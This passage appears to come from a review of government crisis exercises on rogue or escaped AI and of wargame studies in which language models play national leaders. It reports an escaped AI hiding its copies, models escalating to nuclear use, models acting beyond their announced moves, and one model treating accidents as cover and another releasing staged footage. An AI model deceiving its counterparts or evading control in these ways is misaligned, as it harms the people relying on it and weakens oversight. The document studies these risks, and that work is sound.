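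National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. The American players in Robot Insurgency had faced the same problem. Proposals in Europe ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Such simulations would reveal weaknesses, but they are slow to carry out once a crisis has begun. The officials found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information was more useful than staying silent or issuing a broad public warning.

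Another cause of delay was the government's dependence on FlowGPT's developer. Officials had no trustworthy way to test the model, and relied on voluntary risk assessments that the developer might have slanted. The developer had a reason to understate the danger, whereas the company in Two Moonshots had a reason to overstate what its model could do. An independent team able to test models would help in both cases. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, does this work for the British government, so the recommendation serves its interests, but the American players in Two Moonshots asked for much the same thing.

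Ministers might still have delayed even if they had known exactly how dangerous the model was, because the state had sponsored FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a national asset.

One proposed remedy could make this hesitation worse. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. But the more a government spends on a company, the more embarrassing it becomes to shut down the company's product. The leverage would work best if, before any payment, the contract specified what the developer must disclose and who may test the model.

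Even an honest developer might not be able to answer the government's questions about a rogue AI. FlowGPT's developer could at least study how criminals were using the model, but a developer whose AI had escaped and was hiding its activities might have little idea what the AI was doing or where all its copies were.

Negotiations with other countries were also too slow for the crisis. The officials knew they needed international help, because both the models and the attacks crossed borders, and they wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. But all the players in a session sat in a single national cabinet and had no foreign governments to negotiate with, so the finding probably reflects how long they expected negotiations to take.

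Relations between Washington and Beijing partly support their pessimism. AsiaOne notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, although the two armed forces had a crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University expects that nobody in the Chinese system would want to talk until the top leaders had decided on a response, which might take days or longer. A new hotline for AI incidents would not shorten that wait unless the leaders had already authorised someone to answer it. In September 2026, US officials announced plans for an incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

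How much these delays matter depends partly on whether they happen one after another. Imagine a government that takes five weeks to recognise a crisis, two to get the facts from the developer and three to reach an agreement with other countries. If it takes these steps in turn, it needs ten weeks, and attacks growing by 20% a week increase about sixfold in that time. If it starts all three at once, it needs five weeks, and attacks increase about two and a half times. It can question the developer and call its allies before deciding whether to declare a crisis, although an early call might alarm the public if it leaked.

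Between 45 and 60 officials took part in the three exercises, more than in Robot Insurgency, and they worked for governments that would have to respond to a crisis that began elsewhere. But the exercises were meant to help officials engage with AI risks, so they were partly teaching games. The organisers also drew on *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Stephen Clare co-wrote both documents, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The reasons for delay are still believable, because they follow from ordinary features of government.

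### Whom to share intelligence with

The European officials disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted countries or more broadly, including with potential adversaries.

Warning another country may reveal which systems the attackers have entered and how the government noticed, and a hostile state could use both. A government that tolerates cybercriminals might also tip them off. But attackers who can operate from anywhere will move to the countries that received no warning. If a trusted group owned 40% of the computers able to run the dangerous model, perfect security inside the group would still leave the other 60% available. Protecting that 40% would save many victims from criminals, but it might achieve much less against an AI that could rebuild itself from a few surviving copies.

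A government could share part of what it knows, telling every country how to recognise the attack but giving only its allies the list of systems that remain vulnerable. This compromise looks more attractive when the attacker is a rogue AI rather than criminals, because no government has an obvious interest in helping the AI, except perhaps one that believes it can capture it. Keeping the warning secret would be harder, though, because a capable AI might already be inside the network that carries it, while criminals would need luck or an informant to read it.

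### A possible accident at a laboratory

The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation closer to a rogue-AI crisis, although its players could not be sure they were in one. The institute held the simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, during a Johns Hopkins University symposium. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a potential loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later reports added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and China's possible discovery of AGI. The roles included the CIA, the State Department and China.

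An accident, sabotage by a foreign state and a false alarm could all produce the same early reports, but each calls for a different response. News of a Chinese breakthrough makes the choice harder, because a team that closed the laboratory might save the country from an escaped AI or might let China take the lead because of a rumour. Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency present these fears separately, but a real government could easily face them at the same time.

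The institute reported what the teams discussed, including how to verify intelligence, contain the incident and keep the response proportionate, but not what they decided, so its account doesn't show whether the team playing China cooperated. All the roles it named were in governments, so the players may have had nobody from the laboratory to question. That would leave them worse off than the European officials, who had an unreliable developer to question.

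One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Huang also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that would cover every threat. This is one person's impression of one event, though RAND's players had similar complaints. A plan could save time without covering every threat. If it specified who may order a laboratory to disconnect its computers and who must answer the telephone there at night, officials would not have to argue about those questions during an incident, whatever its cause.

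Companies might also act without waiting for a government. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) studied how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of transformative AI in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, using published research, interviews and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the advanced research, the technology changes faster than regulation, and many of its effects occur outside direct state control.

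Those facts about the industry would support the argument without any exercises. The European runs suggest the argument has a limit, because the responsible company's voluntary cooperation was not enough. Other companies may have less to hide. A cloud provider that noticed strange activity from a rented server could suspend the account within minutes, before any ministry had agreed on a threshold. If it was wrong, it would lose a customer's goodwill, but suspending the account would not mean admitting that its own product had caused a disaster.

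### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies have been running their own rehearsals. In October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for a public and political backlash after a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The event they consider most likely is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of rogue agents escaping from a company's tests or a person misusing a model that is already available.

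Such an event resembles the opening of Robot Insurgency, but the planning Curi describes focuses on its political consequences. The planning includes working through worst cases, but is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. The executives believe regulation cannot pass at present, and want to influence the laws politicians will seek after the first catastrophe. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

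OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description is broad enough to include technical containment, so these companies may well rehearse that too. The report is evidence of what worries executives, but not of how prepared their engineers are.

The company planners expect governments to have trouble acting quickly. They assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November 2026 midterm elections, will try to shut AI down fast, but will struggle because Congress may not understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on investment in AI, and people have already downloaded many open-weight models. A Democratic aide was more hopeful, citing cooperation between the parties during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The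 pandemic is the better precedent, because governments shut down large parts of the economy within weeks. In 2008 Congress was rescuing an industry, which is easier to agree on than closing one.

These rehearsals may help a company give officials a clear account of a disaster on the first day. But they also give the company time to decide which facts to emphasise, so officials who depend on that account will find it hard to tell how candid it is and could take longer to learn what happened. Rehearsals might also lead rival companies, which would share an interest in preventing a ban, to unite against regulation sooner than they unite against the AI. Curi does not describe companies rehearsing together, so this is only a possibility.

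The necessary facts may be spread across companies in rival countries. Curi mentions a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. According to the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked an American tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, to help find places to sell it. Anthropic's records might show part of what happened, but a government that suspected an AI of acting alone would also want the evidence from the Chinese side.

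### A Canadian workshop on rogue superintelligence

CIGI's workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office considered loss of control directly. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The workshop was more a structured discussion of possible futures than a game.

The participants considered five situations that might exist by 2030:

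- AI has stopped improving.
- AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and users can mostly control it, though society is vulnerable.
- Two or more superintelligences exist, and people can control them.
- A single superintelligence exists, and people can control it.
- One or more superintelligences exist that nobody can control.

For the last situation, CIGI proposes international cooperation to prevent anyone from developing an uncontrollable superintelligence, which can help only before one exists. This fits Gruetzemacher's point that there is no response left to plan once control cannot be regained, but it gives little guidance on a weaker rogue AI that governments could still contain.

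The report's advice on rival superintelligences could complicate that containment. It suggests that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to reduce the risk of sudden war. It also cites a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. If governments came to expect limited sabotage from one another, they might mistake the first signs of a rogue AI for sabotage allowed under the protocol and respond with their own. Any such protocol would need a way for governments to deny responsibility credibly.

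CIGI recommends cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. If the leading powers refuse, it wants other countries to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Such a coalition could set thresholds, contacts and rules for sharing evidence in advance, which would address much of the delay in the European exercises, but it could not shut down data centres in the United States or China.

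### Rivals in the same room

No published exercise appears to have brought together American and Chinese officials, or staff representing rival AI laboratories, to respond to a rogue AI. Researchers from rival laboratories have taken part in the AI Futures Project's runs, but its published material does not show whether they played together, and playing a role in a game is different from speaking for an employer. In the Canadian workshop, officials discussed rogue superintelligence with people from the industry, but Canada is not one of the two leading AI powers.

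*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US House committees, from both parties, played the US government. CSIS had an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations play the Chinese government. The exercise concerned cyberattacks by China and did not address how Chinese officials would respond to an AI that was also attacking China.

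The closest exercise to a rogue AI scenario that included both Americans and Chinese was about a faulty weapon. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports on a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments. In one role-play between the fictional countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. Nobody had ordered the attack, and an algorithm was at fault.

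A former senior US official who took part said the participants very quickly saw that, with relations between the United States and China so tense, nobody would believe a government that called the death an accident. Neither country could prove it was an accident without extensive earlier work on safety standards and openness about how its weapons behave.

The largest gap in Robot Insurgency is that nobody had to convince Beijing that uncontrolled agents were responsible. The role-play suggests that Beijing might not believe it. A rogue AI could be easier to explain than a stray missile in one respect, because it might also attack its own country. A government whose own hospitals have lost power is more believable when it denies ordering the attack. But investigators can usually tell who owned a missile, while the origin of an AI might be in dispute.

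The evidence is thin, because it comes only from the American side and because exercises designed to make a point often succeed in making it. The former official said that the role-play was meant partly to prove that an algorithm could cause an attack nobody intended. Its organisers also wanted to persuade Chinese participants, who preferred to discuss broad principles, that principles were not enough. Still, the argument does not depend on the game, and the experts acted on it by working on standards for investigating accidents. Each side would probably refuse to let the other lead an inquiry into its armed forces, so it would need another reason to trust that its rival had found and fixed the fault before using the weapon again. Governments would need a similar assurance that a laboratory had shut down a dangerous model.

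The talks also show how long it can take to build even a basic understanding. The two sides discovered that they meant different things by "autonomous weapon" only after writing down their definitions. Americans might say "system" where the Chinese term translated as "platform". It would be better to find such a misunderstanding in talks than early in a crisis, when one government asks the other to shut down "the system".

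Unofficial discussions have since turned to loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China that spring as researchers to make the American case on the risk and listen to their Chinese counterparts. These conversations did not involve a scenario, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the other side during an attack.

Someone may already have run the missing exercise in private. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover only 20 of RAND's hundreds of runs, and Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise. RAND says its players include industry leaders and international partners. Governments that sent officials to rehearse a rogue-AI crisis with their main rival would have good reason to keep it secret, since the exercise would show each side how the other makes decisions under pressure.

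## Crisis games played by language models

Researchers who cannot bring American and Chinese officials together can have large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, play both governments. The models act as national leaders in border disputes, cyberattacks and nuclear crises. No published study appears to have rival states face a rogue AI as a common threat, so this evidence is indirect. It covers how readily models cooperate, whether they do what they announce and how they behave under a deadline. Officials may also consult such models in a real crisis, and some of the results are directly relevant to the advice they would get.

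### Why researchers use models as players

The main attraction of using language models in wargames is speed. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program in which models can play, adjudicate and analyse a wargame. In one example, a model takes less than a minute to work through a tabletop exercise about an incident involving AI, which would take a small group of people twenty minutes or more. This is the closest example of a rogue-AI game with a model as the player, but it has only one player and no rival states.

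Because runs are cheap, researchers can change one condition and repeat the game. Hogan and Brennen also had models lead two fictional countries that both claimed a province. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue the national goal even if it meant war (a hawk). They ran each of the three combinations 20 times, which would take 60 groups of human players. Armed conflict broke out in one game with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks.

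Models also write down a reason for every move. The 21 games in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as in the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Payne had the models assess the situation and predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, so that they could not invent the assessment afterwards. Even so, the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

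### How a typical game works

Many later studies build on the design in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). Eight copies of one model each play a fictional country. A prompt describes the country's history and goals and lists 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each turn represents a day. The copies write private thoughts, choose their actions without seeing the others' choices, and can send each other messages. After 14 days, the researchers score the actions, giving −2 to a peaceful step such as disarmament and 60 to a nuclear attack.

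A separate model adjudicates by summarising what the actions caused, and the players read its summary before the next turn. Snow Globe's adjudicator also turns the players' plans into a story, following the instruction "Include unexpected consequences." Payne used a formula instead of a model. Choosing between the two involves much the same trade-off as choosing between dice and a human facilitator.

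Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Other researchers openly present the crisis as a game, partly because some models refuse to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons. A model that treats the crisis as a board game may take risks that it would advise a real government not to take.

### Early results and a comparison with experts

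All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated to some extent, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training from human feedback. This version of GPT-4 escalated the most.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave people and language models the same crisis. The 107 human players, all with national security expertise, formed 21 teams advising the US president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated similar teams in 80 games each. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. With only 21 human teams, the study could easily miss moderate differences, so some of these matches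 may not be real. In the first of the game's two moves, the models were more likely to escalate than the experts.

The simulated discussions were less realistic than the decisions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Simulations like this cannot show how long a real committee would take to decide. The European officials in RAND Europe's exercises lost time arguing over whether they faced a crisis at all, and a simulated cabinet would probably skip that argument.

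Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference either, although Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves behaved very differently from each other. The results may differ because Hogan and Brennen gave their players different goals, whereas Lamparth and colleagues gave theirs different personalities but the same instructions from the president.

Small changes to the set-up can also reduce how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Prompting it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. The prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, though there had been only about six across ten games without it. Lowering the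 model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the score by up to 48%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result also weakens the case for using models to predict what governments will do. If one added instruction can halve escalation, a researcher has to know which instruction best represents a real president.

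### Threats, promises and deadlines

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted the full 40 turns. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

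The menu included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no player chose any of them. This is partly because of the rules. Each turn, the side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a concession loses territory. The players also have no way to make a binding deal in which both give something up. Rivals facing a rogue AI could both gain from a joint shutdown, so the players' refusal to concede in Payne's games is weak evidence that such rivals would refuse to cooperate.

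Payne's results on honesty are more useful. Each turn, the models announced a move and then chose their actual move, which could differ. The two matched about three-quarters of the time for Claude and GPT-5.2 and half the time for Gemini. Claude's low-level moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in more serious confrontations it usually went further than it had announced. Its record in minor confrontations was therefore a poor guide to its behavior in serious ones. Rivals who build trust through years of minor cooperation on AI could face the same problem when one asks the other to shut down its best model.

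Nobody had agreed to anything in return for these announcements, though. An opponent saw each one only after making its own move that turn, so it could use the announcement to judge the other side's reputation but not to coordinate.

Some of the escalation was accidental. A nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident. A government whose escaped AI attacked a rival would be in a similar position. It would know it had not ordered the attack, but the rival would see only the damage. In several of Payne's games, Claude reasoned that it could use an accident its opponent had mistaken for a deliberate move as cover for further nuclear threats. A government that suspected its rival of exploiting accidents this way would have reason to doubt even an honest claim that an AI had acted alone.

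Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else did. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before it would have lost. An accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened.

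The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. The pattern resembles the last-minute attacks in Intelligence Rising, where players also had nothing to protect after the final turn. A spreading AI would create a deadline too, because a shutdown that would work today may fail next week. Unlike the players, though, leaders would have to live with the consequences.

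### How much depends on the instructions

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected a similar outcome when they had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

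League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's own tendencies. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have blamed the text that models learn from, which contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and much less about how crises calm down. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the lack of assigned goals was not the only difference from Payne's games.

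*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game at George Mason University in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt penalised escalation, and the AI never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty and partly to training text, which she thinks makes models favour reasoned, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain the opposite behaviour. Training text may have both effects, but finding out would require training models on different texts and having them play the same game.

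One model's results across several studies show how much the design matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game with a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One last move, in which a launch guarantees victory without retaliation | 100% of runs in English |

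The first row comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), who asked eight models about 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks, because a game contains many decisions. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns (1 − 0.98²⁰). The number of turns can't explain the rise to 100% in the games with deadlines, because those games were shorter.

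Instructions and circumstances strongly affect what models recommend, but models still differ when both are the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons on its last move against a country without them. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt. When the country was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear strike in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When the country would otherwise lose, Opus recommended a strike in 90% of runs.

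Touchent also found that the language a model reasoned in could matter as much as the choice of model. In the comfortable scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt in English both times. When the English prompt didn't specify a language for reasoning, the model launched in only 40% of runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, so it isn't known whether reasoning in Chinese would lead a model to advise Beijing differently from Washington.

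It is less clear whether newer models are more cautious. GPT-4 chose fewer violent actions than GPT-3.5 in the comparison with human experts, but the much newer models Payne tested used nuclear weapons in almost every game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the design by Rivera and colleagues to newer models, but it also changes the countries, scenarios and actions, so any difference in results may not come from the models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic behaviour or deception. The clearest test would be to run successive models through the same game.

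### Cooperation between models and between allies

Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a country should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons. GLM-4.7 declined in 72% of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%, while ERNIE 4.5 cooperated in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Those figures depend heavily on the answer options, which were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

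A conditional offer is also the most likely first move between rivals facing a rogue AI, with one government offering to close its data centres if the other does the same and lets inspectors check. A game that doesn't allow conditional offers could make players who are willing to cooperate look like defectors. Letting players write their own moves avoids this problem, but then someone has to decide whether the inspections worked.

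The simulation closest to an AI race is *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* by DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L (2026). Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. They compete for computing power, money and influence over three simulated years, while the program simulates the American and Chinese governments. In dozens of trial runs, the companies cooperated more when they communicated. News of a breakthrough in AI safety encouraged openness, and nationalisation encouraged companies to hoard resources.

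These results are preliminary, and the rules make cooperation easier than in reality. Players always tell the truth about their actions, so nobody can defect in secret. The available actions do not include signing an agreement. A jury of Claude, GPT and Gemini models adjudicates the game and awards the scores. Claude improved its position the most, but this may partly be because the Claude model on the jury shares its idea of good behaviour. Players also changed their strategies when the designers changed how much the score rewarded good behaviour.

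The best evidence about a coalition under pressure comes from the human players in the George Mason game. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, complained to the United Nations and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some NATO players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. The AI also invented a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the allies had to debate how to challenge it. The Latvian representative pointed out that the maritime treaty the AI cited provides for no such zones.

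The players had thirty minutes each turn to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance took no action that turn, although individual countries could still act. A rogue AI could exploit a rule like this just by keeping the alliance's members arguing. The game shows how an adversary can divide a coalition, but Wolfe does not report how often the time ran out, so it is unclear how much delay this causes.

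### What a rogue-AI version could test

Robot Insurgency left open whether Beijing would believe that uncontrolled agents were responsible. Models could play both governments hundreds of times while a researcher varied the evidence available on the first day, whether a hotline existed, or where the AI came from. Differences between versions would reveal something about the models and could suggest what to try next with people. The overall rate of cooperation would be much less informative because it would probably depend on the prompt. Models instructed to put humanity's survival first would probably cooperate, while those instructed to come out ahead of their rival might not. Nobody knows which instruction better describes the real leaders, and more runs would not settle that.

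In a rogue-AI game, unlike a nuclear one, a model playing a president would have to decide whether to shut down an AI, possibly one described as a copy of itself. The way its developer trained it to discuss AI might make it more or less willing than a person to order the shutdown. Researchers could check for this by running the same game with a fast-spreading computer virus in place of the rogue AI.

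Models' tendencies matter when officials use them as advisers, even if those tendencies are nothing like a president's. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but as Jensen and colleagues point out, models may still influence the assessments and options that reach those people. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 42% of the questions produced a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who ask the same model the same question could therefore get opposite advice.

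The answers also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% for the United States. Real differences in military doctrine may explain some of this gap. But if rival governments consulted the same model about an attack of unknown origin, it might recommend restraint to one and a threat to the other. Governments could test for this before a crisis by asking their advisory models the same questions repeatedly, from each country's point of view and with a deadline.

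## How well role-play has predicted real decisions

Anyone who draws lessons from a rogue-AI exercise assumes that a person playing a president chooses roughly what a real president would. Researchers cannot test this assumption on a rogue AI, but they have tested it on strikes, takeovers and a near-war whose outcomes they already knew. In those cases, students who acted out a conflict correctly predicted the outcome about twice as often as experts who only read about the conflict.

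### Eight conflicts with known outcomes

Most of this research comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave three groups of people the same short descriptions of real conflicts and the same lists of possible decisions. One group, mostly students, judged which decision was most likely. The second was made up of game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. The third, again mostly students, acted out the conflicts.

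Participants took on their roles before reading about the conflict. In a dispute over nurses' pay, two people played management, two played the union and one played a mediator. They wore name badges, held meetings and talked in private, usually for up to an hour. Sides that had not agreed after 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help. Each group then picked the option from a list that matched its decision, and this counted as a correct forecast if the real parties had made the same decision.

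*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) covers five of the original six conflicts and three new ones. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts and the percentage expected from picking at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
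| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every conflict. If it were no better than the game theorists' forecasts, the chance of it doing better in all eight comparisons would be 1 in 256 (½⁸). Before hearing the result, 77 academics, students and practitioners had typically expected game theorists to be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%.

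Even so, a single role-play predicted the wrong decision almost four times in ten. The most common decision across all the role-plays of a conflict was a much better forecast, and was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. A single run of a rogue-AI exercise therefore gives only the less reliable kind of forecast.

The water dispute is the only one of the eight between governments. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries massed troops on the border. Saudi Arabia mediated, and Syria released more water. Nine of the ten student groups reached that outcome. This is encouraging for people who study crises between states, but it is only one case, and because it ended peacefully, players who simply disliked war would have reached the same outcome.

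In one conflict in Green's first study, players acted as directors of a drug company deciding what to do about a controversial product, and nobody played the patients or the regulator. Role-play was right in 76% of runs, compared with 34% for unaided judgement and 84% for game theorists. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that this case should not count because it involved no interaction. Without it, the game theorists' average accuracy falls from 37% to 28%, about the same as chance.

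That case is relevant because RAND's AGI exercises also put all the players on one side. It suggests that such an exercise can predict what a group with clear interests will do, although an expert might reach the same answer without running the exercise. Role-play predicted decisions better than expert reasoning did in cases where opposing parties had to deal with each other.

### How fair the test was

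Eight conflicts are a small sample, and it is unclear what wider set of conflicts they represent. Green acknowledges that choosing conflicts with readily available information may have favoured ones that are hard to analyse with game theory. The game theorists may also have been capable of better forecasts. Only 21 of the 558 people first contacted for the earlier study sent forecasts. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and there is no evidence that they built formal models.

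In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list of options after the conflict had ended. A writer who knows the ending may include details in the description that point towards it. But everyone read the same descriptions, and students who only read them did little better than chance, so the text alone did not give the answer away. The lists are a bigger problem when applying the results to AI, because they included the real outcome, and nobody can be sure that a list will do so in a crisis without precedent.

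But counting only exact matches may understate how useful role-play was. In the artists' protest, only 4 of 14 groups chose the real decision, in which the government gave in to the artists, but 9 others chose something close to it. Five people rated every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

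The evidence also comes from very few researchers, as Green could find no studies comparing the accuracy of these methods except his own and Armstrong's. An earlier review, Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001), found that role-play was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts in 16% of 172, but Green reused much of that data. The review also concluded that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. A rogue AI would be a large change, but it would involve more than two parties.

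### Wargames as experiments

Green's studies compare role-play with other ways of forecasting. Wargame researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether changing one condition changes what players do.

Suppose RAND wants to know whether identifying the attacker quickly makes officials more willing to work with China. It runs a game at the State Department in which the attacker is identified quickly and one at the Pentagon in which it is identified slowly, and the diplomats cooperate more. That could be because the attacker was identified sooner or because the players were diplomats. If RAND assigns players to the two versions at random, diplomats and officers will tend to be spread evenly between them. Repeating each version many times shows how much results vary between runs of the same version, so RAND can tell whether the gap between the two versions is larger than that.

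Few wargames meet this standard. Practitioners writing in War on the Rocks found that most self-described analytic wargames they had reviewed lacked proper tests of statistical significance or enough control runs. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018), in *Next-generation wargames*, argued that online games could provide large enough samples, because many people could play the same game without travel or a facilitator.

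In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, their nuclear wargame, with 1,275 players. In each game, three players led fictional countries and competed for infrastructure, resources and territory over five rounds. In 209 games, two of the countries had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield nuclear weapons and ones designed to disable electronics.

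The extra weapons made almost no difference to whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. The published coefficients imply that someone did in about 73% of games in both versions. When Reddie and Goldblum put similar choices to people in a survey, the extra weapons did make nuclear use significantly more likely. The support for this idea mentioned earlier, in the discussion of SIGNAL, therefore comes mainly from the survey. People who answer a question about a crisis may choose differently from people who have spent an hour playing through one.

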